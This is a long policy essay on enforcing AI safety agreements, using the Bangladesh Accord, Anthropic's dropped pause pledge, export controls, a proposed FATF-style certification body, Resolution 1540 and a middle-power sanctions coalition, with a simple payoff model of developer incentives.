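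The amount of the first settlement is confidential. IndustriALL, one of the two federations that brought the claims, reported that $2 million of the $2.3 million in the second was for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest was for a fund run by the unions. The repair money comes to roughly $13,000 a factory. The brands had met all the terms by July 2018, according to its *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

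The second settlement came in January 2018, only four months before the first Accord expired, so the threat of expulsion alone probably doesn't explain why the brand paid. The unions could have asked a court in the brand's home country to enforce an award, even if the brand had resigned. The brand may also have wanted to join the next agreement or avoid a hearing, so the case is consistent with the argument for enforceable awards but doesn't prove it.

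The second settlement came 18 months after the first claim, long enough for a developer to train and release several models. The scheme still got many hazards fixed without a final award. *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2020) reports that by the end of the first Accord, inspectors had found more than 150,000 hazards, and factories had fixed nearly 90% of those identified in the initial inspections.

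Each new agreement gave the brands a chance to leave. More than 190 had signed the first. Only 60 had signed its successor by January 2018, but 192 had by March 2019. Sign-ups also started slowly in 2021, when 77 brands had signed the next agreement by its first days, according to Fibre2Fashion's *77 brands commit to garment workers safety with International Accord* (2021). Brands had no obligations under a new agreement until they signed it. The International Accord later announced its 200th signatory, and by September 2026 it had 300, the most for any version. These totals suggest that companies don't always abandon a binding scheme at the first opportunity, though they don't show how many of the original brands left and were replaced.

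The version agreed in 2023 runs for three years and then renews automatically for another three, according to the International Accord. A brand therefore can't leave after the first three years simply by failing to sign again.

The local courts were a more serious threat. Ahlquist and Mosley report that in May 2018 a Bangladeshi High Court ordered the Accord to stop work by November. The Supreme Court suspended the order, but the hundreds of private signatories could not have kept inspectors in the country if the state had insisted on removing them. An AI body would face the same risk in any country whose government wanted to protect its leading company.

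### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic could change this commitment without anyone else's consent, and it dropped it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing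 ahead".

In the model, careless rivals raise k, because a company that follows the rules then loses its position as well as money. If k rises from 4 to 9, the penalty has to exceed 14/0.45, or about 31, to deter cheating, but honest companies won't join if it is above 1/0.05 = 20. No penalty meets both conditions, even though the body and its inspectors haven't changed. Several developers joining together might keep k low, but a company joining alone might lose too much. This weakens the argument that an opt-in body could start with a single willing developer, at least if its rules included costly pauses.

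In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone didn't show that it was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a judgement by RAND, an American research organisation, that the strongest level of security against theft was "currently not possible".

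Ambiguous thresholds are bad for an opt-in body because inspectors and tribunals will make more mistakes. If these mistakes raised q from 0.05 to 0.2, no penalty would meet both conditions, even if the body still caught half of all cheats.

Anthropic's old commitment was probably weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't meet similar standards. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since the announcement would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. A binding contract would strengthen that incentive, which is a good reason to let outside evaluators decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

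Williams and Freund came to see the new policy fairly positively, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on risk. They think admitting that a promise is unrealistic is better than leaving it in place when nobody will honour it. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Critics described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. The change also shows that Anthropic faces few procedural obstacles to revising its policy. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

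Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own work until it matches their overall standard. It will also delay if it has a clear lead, for as long as the lead lasts. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. A body with inspectors at several developers could supply that information and so make useful a promise that is nearly empty today. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

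Some staff at its rivals also want coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, and an opt-in body with only American members would do little to ease that fear.

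In November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still slowed down on its own, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

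A short pause may therefore cost a company less than its February reasoning suggests, but the share price is poor evidence of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. It also notes that outsiders cannot check the original start date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends. Under an opt-in contract, an evaluator could at least confirm that training had not begun.

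### Which developers would stay out

The model can also be used to test the worry that careless developers would stay out. Suppose that k is still 4 for a careful developer but is 12 for a careless one, which has much more to change. The careless developer's k is then higher than the 10 that membership is worth.

The careless developer will never join and comply on these terms, but it may join and cheat. With a penalty of 25, it can expect to gain 10 + 5 − 0.5 × 25 = 2.5 a year by cheating, and it also gets a certificate that makes it look safe. With a penalty of 40, it would expect to lose 5 a year by cheating, so it stays out. The careful developer still gains 4 a year by joining. A body with light penalties may therefore certify companies that break its rules, but raising the penalties may leave it inspecting only the companies that need inspection least.

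The evidence from the clothing industry is less clear-cut. Ahlquist and Mosley used US customs records to find 1,356 importers of clothes from Bangladesh that could have joined a safety scheme after Rana Plaza. Only 24, or under 2%, had signed the Accord or belonged to a company that had. Another 29 were linked in the same way to the Alliance, a rival scheme without legally binding obligations whose members included Gap and Walmart. One importer was in both schemes. The members were larger than average, but their identifiable shipments made up a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some importers hide their names in customs filings.

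Companies were more likely to join if they had consumer brands, were listed on a stock exchange or bought more from Bangladesh. Companies based in the United States were 85% less likely than others to sign the binding Accord but no less likely to join the Alliance. These results show which companies were exposed to public pressure rather than which were careful. Some of the first to sign, such as Primark, had bought clothes from Rana Plaza.

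For AI, this is partly encouraging. Several leading developers sell to the public or have shareholders who dislike scandals, so a careless one might join if customers and investors pushed hard enough, but a defence ministry's laboratory has no such customers or shareholders. American companies' preference for the Alliance is more worrying, because most leading developers are American and some are already planning their own standards body.

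If a developer could get half the benefits by joining a weaker scheme at little cost, staying out of the binding one would be worth about 5 instead of 0. Honest developers would then join the binding scheme only if its penalty were below (10 − 4 − 5)/0.05 = 20, but the penalty has to be above 20 to deter cheating. The weaker scheme would therefore make the binding one unworkable, even if no one thought the weaker rules were better.

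Advocates of opting in reply that customers, insurers and governments can make membership worth more. The model partly supports this. If b rises from 10 to 15 and the penalty is 40, the careless developer can expect 15 − 12 − 2 = 1 a year from joining and complying, and 0 from either cheating or staying out. It therefore joins and has a reason to comply.

Reinecke and Donaghey report that customer pressure led the clothing company Fruit of the Loom to sign the Accord in November 2013. It had already joined the Alliance, but it couldn't afford to lose its sales to American universities, where students campaigned for licences that required the Accord. Universities, hospitals and banks could make similar demands of AI developers. Staff can have some influence too. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell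 the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in those practices.

Insurers could charge members less, or refuse to cover developers that nobody inspects. They would have trouble setting prices because they have almost no record of severe AI accidents, and the richest developers could do without insurance for many ordinary claims. Governments can offer a stronger incentive by making a certificate a condition of their own contracts.

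These benefits have to go only to members. Ahlquist and Mosley point out that safer factories protected the reputation of every brand that bought from Bangladesh, including the brands that paid nothing. If inspections prevented an AI disaster, careless developers would also enjoy the public's trust, and they could spend the money they had saved on more chips. Government contracts and lower insurance premiums avoid this problem because non-members can't share them.

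The hypothetical company would still have little reason to join if it sold mainly at home and its own government bought from it without asking for a certificate. Foreign customers could make membership more valuable only if the company wanted their business.

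## Reaching outsiders through law, trade and supplies

A government can still use its own laws, purchases and exports to pressure a developer that won't join any agreement. Unlike punitive sanctions, these measures apply to everyone who lacks a required safeguard, and the government lifts them once the safeguard is in place. How well they work depends on the outsider.

| Means | Developer in a party state that hasn't opted in | Private developer in a non-party state | Non-party state's own project |
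| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law of the host state | Yes | Only if the host agrees | No |
| Law on foreign firms | Yes, where it sells | If it sells or owns something abroad | Hardly ever |
| Refusal to buy | Yes | If it wants foreign customers | No |
| Refusal to supply | Yes | If it can't get supplies elsewhere | If it can't get supplies elsewhere |
| Security Council duties on states to control private actors | Through its government | Through its government | No |

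### What a host government can do in a few days

Some legislatures already impose rules on developers that never opted in. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both took effect in 2026 and set transparency and safety duties for frontier developers, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

Ministers can act much faster than legislatures, as the American order against Anthropic's two newest models showed in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and the Commerce Department restricted access to them that Friday (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department's letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. An American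 company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

*Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The episode lasted less than three weeks, which is shorter than the 30 days snapback would need.

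The cut-off had large side effects. American users lost the models along with everyone else, including users in allied countries who had little to do with the dispute. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *The Moonshot* that Washington never seriously considered the effect on allies. A country that fears another cut-off may decide it needs its own frontier model, although Leicht has doubts about that conclusion. Each such project would add another developer for a future agreement to cover. In the United States, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

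Officials had used an export law to address a mainly domestic cybersecurity worry. Mondaq notes that the department took two new steps by treating a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that a government without clear legal authority over AI will keep using emergency tools that are poorly suited to the problem, and recommends a narrow emergency power with written findings and strict time limits. Party states could pass such laws before they need them. These laws should include the power to halt a training run, because the June order only controlled who could use models that Anthropic had already trained.

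None of this helps when the host government supports the developer, as in the hypothetical case. Other states then have to act from outside.

### Law over foreign firms

Under the "effects doctrine", a state can apply its law to some conduct abroad that affects it at home. In 1945 an American court applied US competition law to a Canadian company that had joined an aluminium cartel in Switzerland, because the cartel was meant to affect American imports and did. The EU's highest court accepted a similar test in 2017. If an AI agent running in a non-party state broke into a Finnish hospital's computers, Finland could use this doctrine to treat the break-in as a crime under Finnish law.

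Most regulators prefer to tie their rules to sales, which are easier to prove. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model from the market.

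A state needs permission to enforce its law in another country, so in practice it can collect a fine from a foreign developer only from property or income within its reach. The developer's own government may also tell it not to comply. The EU has forbidden European companies to obey certain American sanctions since 1996, and China gave itself a similar power in 2021.

The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory would mostly fall outside the Act. A defence ministry's project would be even harder to reach, because courts generally refuse to judge the sovereign acts of foreign states.

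### Refusing to buy

Few countries have a market large enough to make a frontier developer change its practices. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr therefore propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU states act together, according to a summary of their Project Syndicate article in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A company could sell in any of these markets only if it accepted independent audits and tests before deployment. The governments would share testing facilities and jointly fund safety research and monitor incidents. LaForge and Orr want a joint agenda with clear red lines ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

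Suppose that meeting the safety rules would cost a developer $3 billion a year and that it makes a profit of $1 billion a year in each of six markets. If one government imposed the rules alone, the developer would leave that market, giving up $1 billion to save $3 billion. If all six governments imposed the same rules, it would lose $6 billion by leaving, so it would comply. It would still comply if two of the six dropped the rules, but if a third government did too, it would have nothing to gain by complying.

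A threat to stop buying also has to be believable, and the buyers would lose some of the best tools for science, business and defence against cyberattacks. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates should focus more on middle powers' national interests than on global governance. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that middle powers can enforce a pause, though they can draft standards and give them legitimacy. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an AI policy adviser said at a June meeting in Ottawa that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

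Much of this criticism doesn't apply to LaForge and Orr's proposal, because they ask for less than a pause. A developer could accept testing before deployment and still sell the model afterwards. Most of the leading American companies want customers in Europe, India and Japan, so a joint condition could probably change how they test and release models. It would have little effect on what they train for their own use.

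### Refusing to supply

Even an AI project that sells nothing has to buy chips, and a few companies in a few countries dominate the supply chain for the most advanced ones. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, South Korean firms make much of the high-speed memory, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML would need to ship those machines to China. The United States goes further and requires licences for many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can block a sale between two foreign companies.

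These refusals work at different speeds. A cloud company or model developer can cut off a customer's access within minutes. If a state stops selling chips, the target can keep using the ones it has but can't easily add to or replace them. A ban on chip-making machines may take years to have much effect, though it could last longest.

Restricting the supply of chips is the only measure short of force that has much effect on a non-party state's own AI project, because even a defence ministry that is indifferent to foreign customers needs the same chips as everyone else.

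ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models' outputs, reuse methods that American companies have proved, and get some American chips through smuggling. Governments could restrict some of this but not all, since researchers also learn from published work and conversation. Refusing to supply chips and models might therefore widen the gap by several months, though probably not by the full seven.

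### Trade rules for non-parties

Two treaties restricted both buying from non-members and selling to them, and nearly every country joined both. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990. In 1993 they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties and importing products containing CFCs from them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

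South Korea exported cars and refrigerators, and it joined in February 1992, before the ban on products took effect. By 2009 every UN member had joined. But trade rules were only part of the reason. In 1990 richer countries agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries' costs. China and India, which had refused to join without such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market. It is hard to say how many countries would have joined because of the trade ban alone.

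The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Since 2000 it has banned parties from trading with non-parties in certain chemicals that have both industrial and military uses. Parties also need assurances from the buyer before they export some less dangerous chemicals to non-parties. The American chemical industry told senators that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate, which also had military and diplomatic reasons to support the treaty, approved it five days before it took effect.

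The Chemical Weapons Convention grew from 87 parties in 1997 to 193, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out. Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes. The trade rules gave countries with a chemical industry a good reason to join, but they had much less effect on governments that thought their security depended on staying out. An AI agreement would probably have the same difficulty attracting a state that regarded its AI project as a weapon.

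Parties to the Montreal Protocol could also test a refrigerator for CFCs, but customs officers cannot tell from a piece of software whether its developer followed safety rules during training. An AI agreement would therefore need another way to decide whose products to admit.

### The Financial Action Task Force

To address this problem, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed an international standards body in a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December (Trager, 2026). The body would judge how well each state regulates its own developers, and members would trade AI technology only with states that met the body's criteria. The closest model for this approach, known as jurisdictional certification, is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

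The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7 group of rich democracies, and it isn't based on a treaty. Its assessors look at whether a country's laws and regulators stop dirty money, but they don't inspect banks. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on its grey list and the worst cases on a black list. Members must apply extra checks to dealings with blacklisted countries.

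Private banks supply most of the pressure. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has a few small clients in a country listed by the FATF. If it mishandles one suspicious payment, it could face an enormous fine and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. The clients bring in too little money to justify that risk, so the bank drops them. When other banks do the same, borrowing and moving money become harder and more expensive across the whole country. Its government then has a reason to change the law, even though it never agreed to take orders from the FATF.

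Trager reports that the FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre, and that about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Shlomit Wagman, who helped design and evaluate the standards, makes a similar case in *Fortune* (2026) for using the model for AI, and credits the model's success to a coalition wide enough to make evasion costly.

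The evidence that the FATF has reduced crime is much weaker. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of countries complying with FATF recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It adds that money laundering is hard to measure, so it is difficult to tell how much of it the new laws prevented. An AI body would have the same difficulty if it counted laws rather than checking what developers did.

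### Trager's proposal for AI

States could found the AI body at a summit or through a ministerial declaration, and Trager thinks they could build it within months. Its members would agree on public safety standards. They might ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require states to make their companies accept monitoring and safety tests by outsiders. They could also require strict supervision and a way to stop the process when AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement. The body would have to revise these rules quickly. Trager points out that the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

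The body would then read each state's laws and certify or list the state. For instance, assessors could check whether the United States requires companies to report incidents by reading its statutes and executive orders, without visiting any sites. Under the earlier design by Trager and colleagues, assessors would also grade a state's ability to enforce those laws. One version would require states to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, any company doing large training runs, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

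Members could refuse AI products and services from companies whose supply chains ran through a badly regulated state. They could also refuse to sell such states advanced chips, cloud computing or the best models. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan materials for making chips. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, adds that states that met the standards would get access to advanced models and computing power, and could get trade agreements.

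Companies that rent out computing power would play the role that banks play for the FATF, monitoring their own machines for violations and reporting them. Because every member would impose the same duty, no provider would lose customers to a laxer rival. The body could gradually use this monitoring and reporting to build a worldwide register of computing power. Trager would supplement it with agreements under which leading developers share information directly.

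The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so Trager would give them permanent seats in a core group that decided by consensus, though they would still have to follow the rules. He expects both to join, especially if their trading partners do, because membership would help their companies sell abroad. It is mildly encouraging that Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed on joint safeguards. But Trump has also posted that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (The Conversation, *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, 2026), and his government told the Security Council in September that it rejects global control.

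If the United States and China both stayed out, Trager would start the body without them. It could still reduce the danger from other countries, and he argues that American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep access to markets and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

The comparison with the FATF is weakest here. The FATF had the United States and the dollar behind it from the beginning, and its lists mostly hurt countries much smaller than its members. An AI body founded without the United States or China would be trying to pressure the two strongest AI powers. It would do better against the hypothetical company, provided all the world's main chip suppliers belonged to the body and the company's host was a smaller state that depended on imported chips.

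If the United States and China joined, a consensus rule might let either block its own listing. The FATF has grey-listed members, including Türkiye and South Africa, but powerful countries are harder to list. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had asked it to. The AI body could exclude a state from the vote on its own grade, though the United States and China might then refuse to join.

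Trager accepts that the body he proposed could not check compliance as closely as nuclear arms control does, and that it could not stop secret state projects without chip tracking and on-site inspections. The 2023 design was limited to civilian AI from the start. Within that limit, certification has a practical advantage over a trigger or an opt-in contract because assessors can grade a state that has signed nothing, and its neighbours can act on the grade using ordinary trade law.

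### Resolution 1540

The Security Council can go beyond incentives and order every state to control the private actors on its territory. It did so in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required all states to pass and enforce laws against private actors making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against anyone helping or financing them. States also had to guard related materials and control their export. The resolution also bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

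A similar resolution on AI could require every government to license large training runs and make developers report serious incidents. The host state in the hypothetical case would then have a legal duty to supervise the company, even if that state disagreed with the rules. The other states wouldn't gain a right to enter the data centre, but they could point to a clear breach if the host did nothing.

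Nearly all states have reported at least once to the committee that oversees Resolution 1540, but many still lack some of the laws the resolution requires. The committee can offer advice and help but cannot impose penalties itself. The resolution also covers only actors not acting under a state's lawful authority. An AI version with the same wording would miss government projects, and a host state could protect a private company by giving it a government mandate.

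The five permanent members agreed on Resolution 1540 in 2004 partly because none of them wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons. They have less in common on frontier AI, where the private actors include the leading companies of two of the five, so a narrow text has a better chance of passing. Resolution 1540 arguably already obliges states to stop private actors from using a model to make a biological weapon, since it covers help of any kind. The Council could say so explicitly and ask governments to make developers test for that danger. This would be close to the weapons ban that Amodei proposed to the Council in September, and it would not need a new theory of the Council's powers.

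### Leaks, home markets and home-made chips

Trade restrictions also fail if one member supplies what the others withhold. Exporters lose money by refusing a sale, and each can excuse selling if it thinks a competitor would do so anyway. Even a government that favours restrictions may change its mind. On 9 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds (Boris Babic and Brian Wong, *Fortune*, 2026). A year later, the podcaster Rob Wiblin thought majorities of both parties in Congress probably supported restoring and strengthening the controls and acting against smugglers (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

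Trager and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the exporters united. Members could promise not to sell anything that another member had refused to sell, as some existing export-control groups do. They could also make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Governments normally have to find the will to punish a violator, but under this rule trade would stop automatically unless they took political action to continue it. This could also make the system brittle. If one very large market left, the other members would have to cut it off or abandon the rule, and several might leave too.

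A large home market also helps a developer hold out. A Chinese company can earn a great deal without selling in Europe, and it has many customers in countries that care more about price. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that American models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. Input text that cost $5 to process with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $0.14 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, so revenue has shifted less than use.

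China also founded its own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist Michael McFaul warns that developing countries will ignore lectures about China if Chinese firms offer cheaper AI models and nobody offers an alternative. A safety coalition could respond partly by admitting Chinese models that pass the same tests, and partly by giving poorer members affordable access to certified models. It would also have to stay separate from Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chips, computing power and minerals. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes membership of that alliance as conditional on geopolitical alignment. If countries think adopting a safety standard means taking sides, those on the other side have little reason to meet it.

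Chip restrictions also encourage the target country to make its own chips. Chinese companies already produce AI chips, but not enough good ones to meet demand. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet made working chips with it. If they succeed, the Dutch refusal to sell China these machines will matter much less. Advocates of chip controls can fairly argue that a delay of several years is valuable because the danger may come within that time. The delay helps only if governments use it to reach an agreement, because the restrictions will be weaker when it ends.

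### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating one member's goods worse than another's, so a listed country might bring a case. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions to be upheld. Trade agreements allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, and others that a state considers necessary for its essential security. To judge whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels consider how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. An agreed international standard would help the restrictions meet several of these criteria.

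The WTO has already ruled on a trade ban that depended on certifying countries. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. The United States had demanded essentially its own programme from every exporting country, rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats used the right equipment, and negotiated seriously with only some of the exporting countries. It then began to accept programmes about as effective as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure.

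An AI body should therefore accept different laws that achieve similar safety, negotiate with every affected state, and give a well-run company in a badly regulated country some way to qualify. This last measure would weaken the pressure on the country's government, but it would reward the company for cooperating.

Retaliation by a powerful government may matter more to a coalition than losing a WTO case. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a legal challenge could drag on indefinitely. If a coalition blocked American models, Washington could respond much sooner with tariffs or by withholding chips. Coalition members would need to agree beforehand on how to help whichever of them Washington targeted first.

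### Openly released model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, loses control of the model. Anyone can download the file, run it on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A foreign government may have no sale to block, and withdrawing the original file doesn't remove the copies.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months, so the dangers of closed models reach open ones after a delay. In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose today's frontier risks unless someone intervenes. Theft could have a similar result even if developers don't publish their weights. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China's government is already stealing weights from American companies.

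Governments still have some control over how people use an open model. They can make large hosting sites remove it, forbid companies from building it into products, and require cloud providers to watch for dangerous uses. Running thousands of copies at once takes a lot of chips, probably in a data centre that an inspector or supplier can find. These measures would slow the spread of a dangerous model and limit the scale of its use, but they would not stop a small group that needed only one copy to help design a pathogen.

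The host state can do far more before a model is published, by requiring tests and forbidding release if the model fails. A certification body could make such a law part of its minimum standard, and a host that refused to pass one would risk losing its supply of chips. If the host still refused and the developer already had enough chips to finish training, other states could not prevent the release by declining to trade.

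## Sanctions, sabotage and force against outsiders

Once the company in the hypothetical case has enough chips and its host government refuses to act, other states have two options left. They can penalize the host country for letting the training run continue, using embargoes and asset freezes, or stop the run themselves by sabotage or military force.

### A coalition without the United States or China

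In 2025 the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI published a plan for using both options, against the two strongest AI powers if necessary. Middle powers, which have economic weight but little chance of building the most capable AI, would sign an agreement to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. They would press outsiders to join a system of verified limits such as the one MIRI designed.

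The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. A smaller group would provoke the superpowers without having much leverage over them. The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a quarter of world GDP but under a tenth of the world's people. They would need India, which did not join the September call, or several other large developing countries.

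| Measure | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Export controls on AI hardware and software, and limits on imports of AI services | Against non-members, once the agreement is in force |
| Tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions | When someone pursues dangerous AI research outside the verified limits |
| Broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation | As that research becomes more dangerous |
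| Self-defence, including force | In extreme cases, which members would treat like an imminent armed attack |

The agreement would state the penalty for crossing each line, and all the members would impose it together. Outsiders would know what to expect, and any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

Conjecture and ControlAI justify these measures by arguing that a state that automated all AI research would keep extending its lead until no rival could resist it. Nuclear-armed rivals can deter each other indefinitely, but states losing such an AI race could act only before it ended.

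An online commenter on the plan objected that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. Amadori, who co-wrote the plan, found this reasonable and said it was why the plan includes self-defence. He said he would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its penalties. He thought that if it formed late, sanctions might at least slow the superpowers while the middle powers got "more serious with their military deterrence".

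The more damaging objection was that the United States could pressure members individually. Suppose the coalition has twenty members and Washington imposes tariffs that cost one of them $20 billion. If all twenty share the loss, each pays $1 billion, and the coalition probably survives. But Washington could instead threaten every member with a $20 billion loss and offer to spare the first five to leave. Sharing would no longer help, because the average loss would still be $20 billion, and every member would have a reason to leave before the others.

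Amadori called this a good point that the first version of the plan had not dealt with. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but these would also make states more reluctant to join. He relied more on conviction, because a government that expects American superintelligence to end its country's independence, even in the best case, would be hard to tempt away. Few governments seem to believe this yet, judging by the modest demands in the September call.

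Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks it has no way to de-escalate, gives members strong incentives to defect, and could never win the agreement of such different governments. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that the United States needs allies to beat China, so middle powers should help it and use that need as leverage. Washington could therefore offer a wavering coalition member concessions in return for its help. Another commenter thought some middle powers might prefer to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which may cost less than an AI industry and wouldn't require them to give up any sovereignty to a coalition.

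### Sanctions and countermeasures

A state may do unfriendly things that break no rule, such as refusing visas, ending aid or declining to trade where no treaty requires it. Lawyers call this retorsion. It is lawful even if the target has done nothing unlawful, so most of the coalition's early measures are fairly safe legally.

Harsher sanctions may break the sanctioning state's own obligations, for example under a trade treaty or the rules that protect a foreign central bank's assets. A state can justify this as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act in response to another state's earlier breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The breach must have injured the responding state. That state must normally ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, keep its response proportionate to the injury, and stop when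 the breach ends. It may not use force.

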